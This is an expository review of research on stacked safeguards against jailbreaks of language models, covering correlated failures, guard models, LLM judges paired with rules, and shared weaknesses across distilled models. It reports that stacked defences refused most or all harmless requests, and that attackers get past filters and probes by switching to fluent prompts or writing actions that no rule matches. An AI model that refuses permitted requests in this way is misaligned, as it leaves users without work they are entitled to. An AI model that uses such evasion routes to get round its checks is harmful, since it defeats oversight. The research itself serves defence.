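For each safeguard, the researchers recorded which of the 100 requests the genetic search attack got past it, then correlated these results for every pair of safeguards. The attack alone can make the results similar, so as a baseline they ran it three times against the unprotected model, with different random choices. The results of these runs had an average pairwise correlation of 0.620.

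For the 15 pairs without the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Five exceeded the baseline, by at most 0.026. The three estimates used for the baseline ranged from 0.564 to 0.658, and the median 95% interval for a pair was 0.34 wide, so the experiment couldn't distinguish any of these pairs from the baseline. After two runs, no pair exceeded the baseline, but the third run lowered the baseline enough that five did.

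The baseline correlation is already close to the highest that any pair could reach, so this null result doesn't show that the safeguards fail independently. Independent failures would give a correlation near zero. Even two identical copies of a safeguard wouldn't correlate perfectly if attacked in separate runs, because the attack's results vary from run to run. When Alotaibi and Ahmed corrected for this randomness, the 15 correlations rose to between 0.94 and 1.08. A true correlation can't exceed 1, so the values above 1 mean that the uncorrected correlations were already as high as the noise allowed.

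Attacks could therefore still succeed on nearly the same requests under each of these six safeguards. Five of the safeguards barely reduced the genetic search's success, so comparing two of those five was much like comparing two runs with no defence.

The six pairs that include the guard model had correlations of only 0.014 to 0.110. These low values don't show that the guard complements the other defences, because the correlation can't exceed about 0.10 when success rates are as unequal as 3% and 74%.

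Research on ordinary classifiers had already shown that diversity scores can mislead. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared ten such scores and doubted that they help much in building real ensembles. In one of their examples, two of three classifiers are always right and the third is always wrong, so the majority vote is always right. A score based on how evenly the votes split gives this ensemble the maximum diversity. It gives the same score when two classifiers are always wrong and one is always right, although the majority vote is then always wrong.

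### Why difficult cases make failures coincide

Two safeguards can fail together without sharing any mechanism if some attacks are harder for both to stop. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, describe this for two intrusion detectors. Let θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) be the chances that detectors A and B miss attack x, and let Q_A and Q_B be their average miss rates over all attacks. Even if the two detectors err independently on each particular attack,

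P(both miss) = Q_A Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive when the same attacks tend to be hard for both detectors. Suppose each detector misses 10% of one type of attack and 50% of another, and the two types are equally common. Each misses 30% on average, so multiplying the averages gives a joint miss rate of 9%. The actual joint rate is 13%, because both miss 1% of the easy type and 25% of the hard type. If the type that was easy for A were hard for B, and vice versa, the joint rate would be 5%. Littlewood and Strigini therefore advise designers to measure detectors separately on each type of attack.

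Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated how much of the correlation came from differences between requests. They fitted a model in which the log-odds of success against safeguard d on request i are

α_d + uᵢ

where α_d depends only on the safeguard and uᵢ only on how easily the model can be made to answer the request. For the 15 pairs, this model alone predicts an average correlation of 0.487, or 83% of the observed 0.585. A second method, which holds constant how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, lowered the average to 0.171, a reduction of 71%. On Llama 2 the reduction was only 34%, so the size of the effect depends on the target.

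An attacker can also change the mix of attacks that these averages depend on. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt with a ready-made adversarial suffix but none of the fluent prompts from the genetic search. The middle-layer probe blocked 89% of plain harmful requests, 22% of those with the suffix and none of the fluent prompts. The two defences complement each other well against a fixed mixture of plain requests and suffixes, but an attacker who switches to fluent prompts gets past both.

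### Two safeguards facing the same prompt

To test whether the safeguards fail on the same prompts, the researchers ran the final 800 prompts from one round of genetic searches through every safeguard and the unprotected model. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts, so both passed on the model's own answers. This correlation is therefore not evidence of a shared weakness. The token-anomaly filter blocked 7 prompts, the middle-layer probe 30 and the guard model 786.

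Without the unprotected model for comparison, an evaluator could easily mistake inactive safeguards for similar ones. A safeguard can also block many prompts while changing few outcomes. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its results had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

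### Attacking the assembled stack

A designer who has tested each safeguard separately might estimate the stack's weakness by counting the requests that got past every member. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this estimate with a genetic search against the assembled stack:

| Stack on Vicuna | Requests that got past every member separately | Attack on the assembled stack | Best member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
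| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Both filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly filter and perturbation aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |

The estimate was too low for all five stacks without the guard model, and each difference was statistically significant. Multiplying the members' separate success rates would have given a far worse estimate, 14% for the six-member stack.

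The randomness of the attack is enough to explain the gap for the four pairs, though Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute it to interactions between the safeguards. If the attack succeeds 74% of the time and the correlation between runs is 0.62, two separate runs against the unprotected model would both succeed on about 67% of requests. Counting only those requests makes the estimate 7 points too low even without safeguards, close to the gaps of 7 to 9 points for the four pairs. Requiring success in six separate runs lowers the estimate further. The practical warning still holds, because the attacker needs only one successful run against the finished stack.

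Interactions between safeguards are a better explanation for the false refusals, since testing harmless requests involves no random search. Tested one at a time, the safeguards refused 60 of 100 harmless requests between them, but the assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. If the safeguards had refused independently, they would have refused 81 between them. The refusal-priming prompt changes the model's instructions and the aggregator changes the user's prompt, and together they seem to cause refusals that neither causes alone. The stack also refused 398 of 400 harmless requests chosen because models tend to refuse them.

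Adding the other six safeguards to the guard model therefore reduced attack success under the genetic search only from 3.0% to 2.3%, or by two attempts out of 300, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 26% to 83%. The six safeguards without the guard did worse than the guard alone on both measures, letting through 57% of the attacks and refusing 82% of the harmless requests.

On Llama 2, none of 300 attack attempts against the seven-member stack succeeded, but the stack also refused all 500 harmless requests. Even without safeguards, the model refused half of the standard harmless set. The genetic search succeeded against the unprotected model only about 15% of the time, and the three baseline correlations ranged from 0.171 to 0.504, too widely to compare pairs usefully. More generally, the method provides little information about safeguards that rarely fail.

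The labels add some uncertainty because harmful answers were identified by automatic judging. A human annotator checked 618 answers, most of them difficult cases, and found more successful attacks than the automatic judging had. With the human labels, the baseline on Vicuna fell to 0.594 and no pair was above it, so the main comparison didn't depend on the automatic labels. But 100 requests and three runs are few for ranking pairs, and both targets are small models from 2023. Newer models, longer conversations or other safeguards could give different results.

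### Rules combined with language-model judges

All but one of those seven safeguards depend on a neural network. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, compared language-model judges with a more distant mechanism, a set of 174 hand-written text-matching rules. The test used 1,119 examples of actions by AI agents, 560 of which a check should block. To express how much a combination is worth, Yang converts its joint miss rate P into an equivalent number of independent checks:

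n = ln P / ln g

where g is the geometric mean of the members' own miss rates. Two judges that each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions both missed 5.2%, while independent judges would both have missed 1.1%. The pair was therefore worth 1.3 checks. The rules missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of these judges both missed only 1.3%, which makes that pair worth about 2.1. Using judges from different companies brought no clear improvement.

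Improving a check's accuracy didn't by itself make it more useful to the stack. An extra package of rules cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses, but every group of three judges already caught the actions that the extra rules caught.

Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, but couldn't establish that they were independent. One of the three data sets covered areas the rules weren't written for, such as cloud accounts, and there the rules missed 53% of dangerous actions. On an outside data set that was hard for every check, the failures of pairs of rules and judges were about halfway between complete overlap and independence. No attacker adapted to the checks in any of these tests, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches.

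Larger panels of judges have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine language models had an average pairwise correlation of 0.391. The usual formula for the effective number of votes gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas the expected number for independent judges is less than one.

A designer may be able to find less similar models without labelled test data. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the answers of 38 models to open-ended prompts. They measured how much better two models' answers compress together than apart, after correcting for length and character frequencies. Pairs whose answers shared less structure also gave the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated benchmarks, though the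 relationship was modest (average partial correlation −0.22). Five-model ensembles chosen for low shared structure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority voting than equally capable ensembles. These were ordinary mistakes, so the measure would need testing under attack before anyone relied on it to search over safeguards.

### Weaknesses shared across models

Under attack, one can ask how many different inputs an attacker needs to break a whole group of models. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, turn this into a score. For a group of M models and a target share 1 − δ,

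SAR = (1/M) × the smallest number of inputs that together break at least a share 1 − δ of the models

Suppose one input breaks five of eight models, another breaks two more and a third breaks the last, and no smaller set of inputs breaks all eight. The score for breaking all eight is 3/8, and the score for breaking half is 1/8. A low score means the models share weaknesses.

Finding the smallest set of inputs that together break all the models is too hard in practice, so the researchers look for one input that breaks as many models as possible, remove those models and repeat. If there are T models, and each input found breaks at least α times as many of the remaining models as the best possible input would, this procedure uses at most 1 + (ln T)/α times the minimum number of inputs. For eight models, even a perfect attack (α = 1) could use up to about three times the minimum, and nobody knows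 α for a real attack.

The researchers first tested the score on groups of 20 classifiers for handwritten digits. Groups with more varied architectures and training had higher scores. They then trained the most varied group further on 240,000 images labelled by a single teacher network. The score fell noticeably, meaning the classifiers' weaknesses had become more alike, but attacks on individual classifiers succeeded about as often as before.

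For language models, the researchers used 100 harmful requests and a joint attack that scores each candidate prompt on all the models it has yet to break. They fine-tuned each group on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1 and then on text from Claude Opus, a process known as distillation. The average number of inputs needed to break every model fell at each step:

| Group | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 text | After Claude Opus text as well |
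|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Eight models | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

These results are harder to interpret than those for digits, because fine-tuning can also weaken each model individually. In a third group of ten small models, the score for breaking 85% of them fell by 15.0%, while average individual robustness fell by 5.3%. A request gets the maximum score of 1 if the attack can't break enough models, so making one resistant model easier to break can lower the score even if the models share no more weaknesses than before. Isolating the effect of a common teacher would require a comparison group in which each model learns from a different teacher.

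The score describes models that different companies deploy separately, where the attacker can send each one a different input. In a majority-vote ensemble, all members receive the same input, so the attacker needs a single input that breaks more than half of them. Such an input could exist even when breaking every model in the group takes many inputs.

Whether two models come from the same company seems to be a poor guide to how many weaknesses they share. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) maps the weaknesses of five language models onto a grid of behaviours. For each pair of models, it measures overlap as the number of grid cells where both are weak divided by the number where at least one is. The overlap was highest, at 0.69, for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which come from different companies. It was lowest, at 0.48, for two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 3.5.
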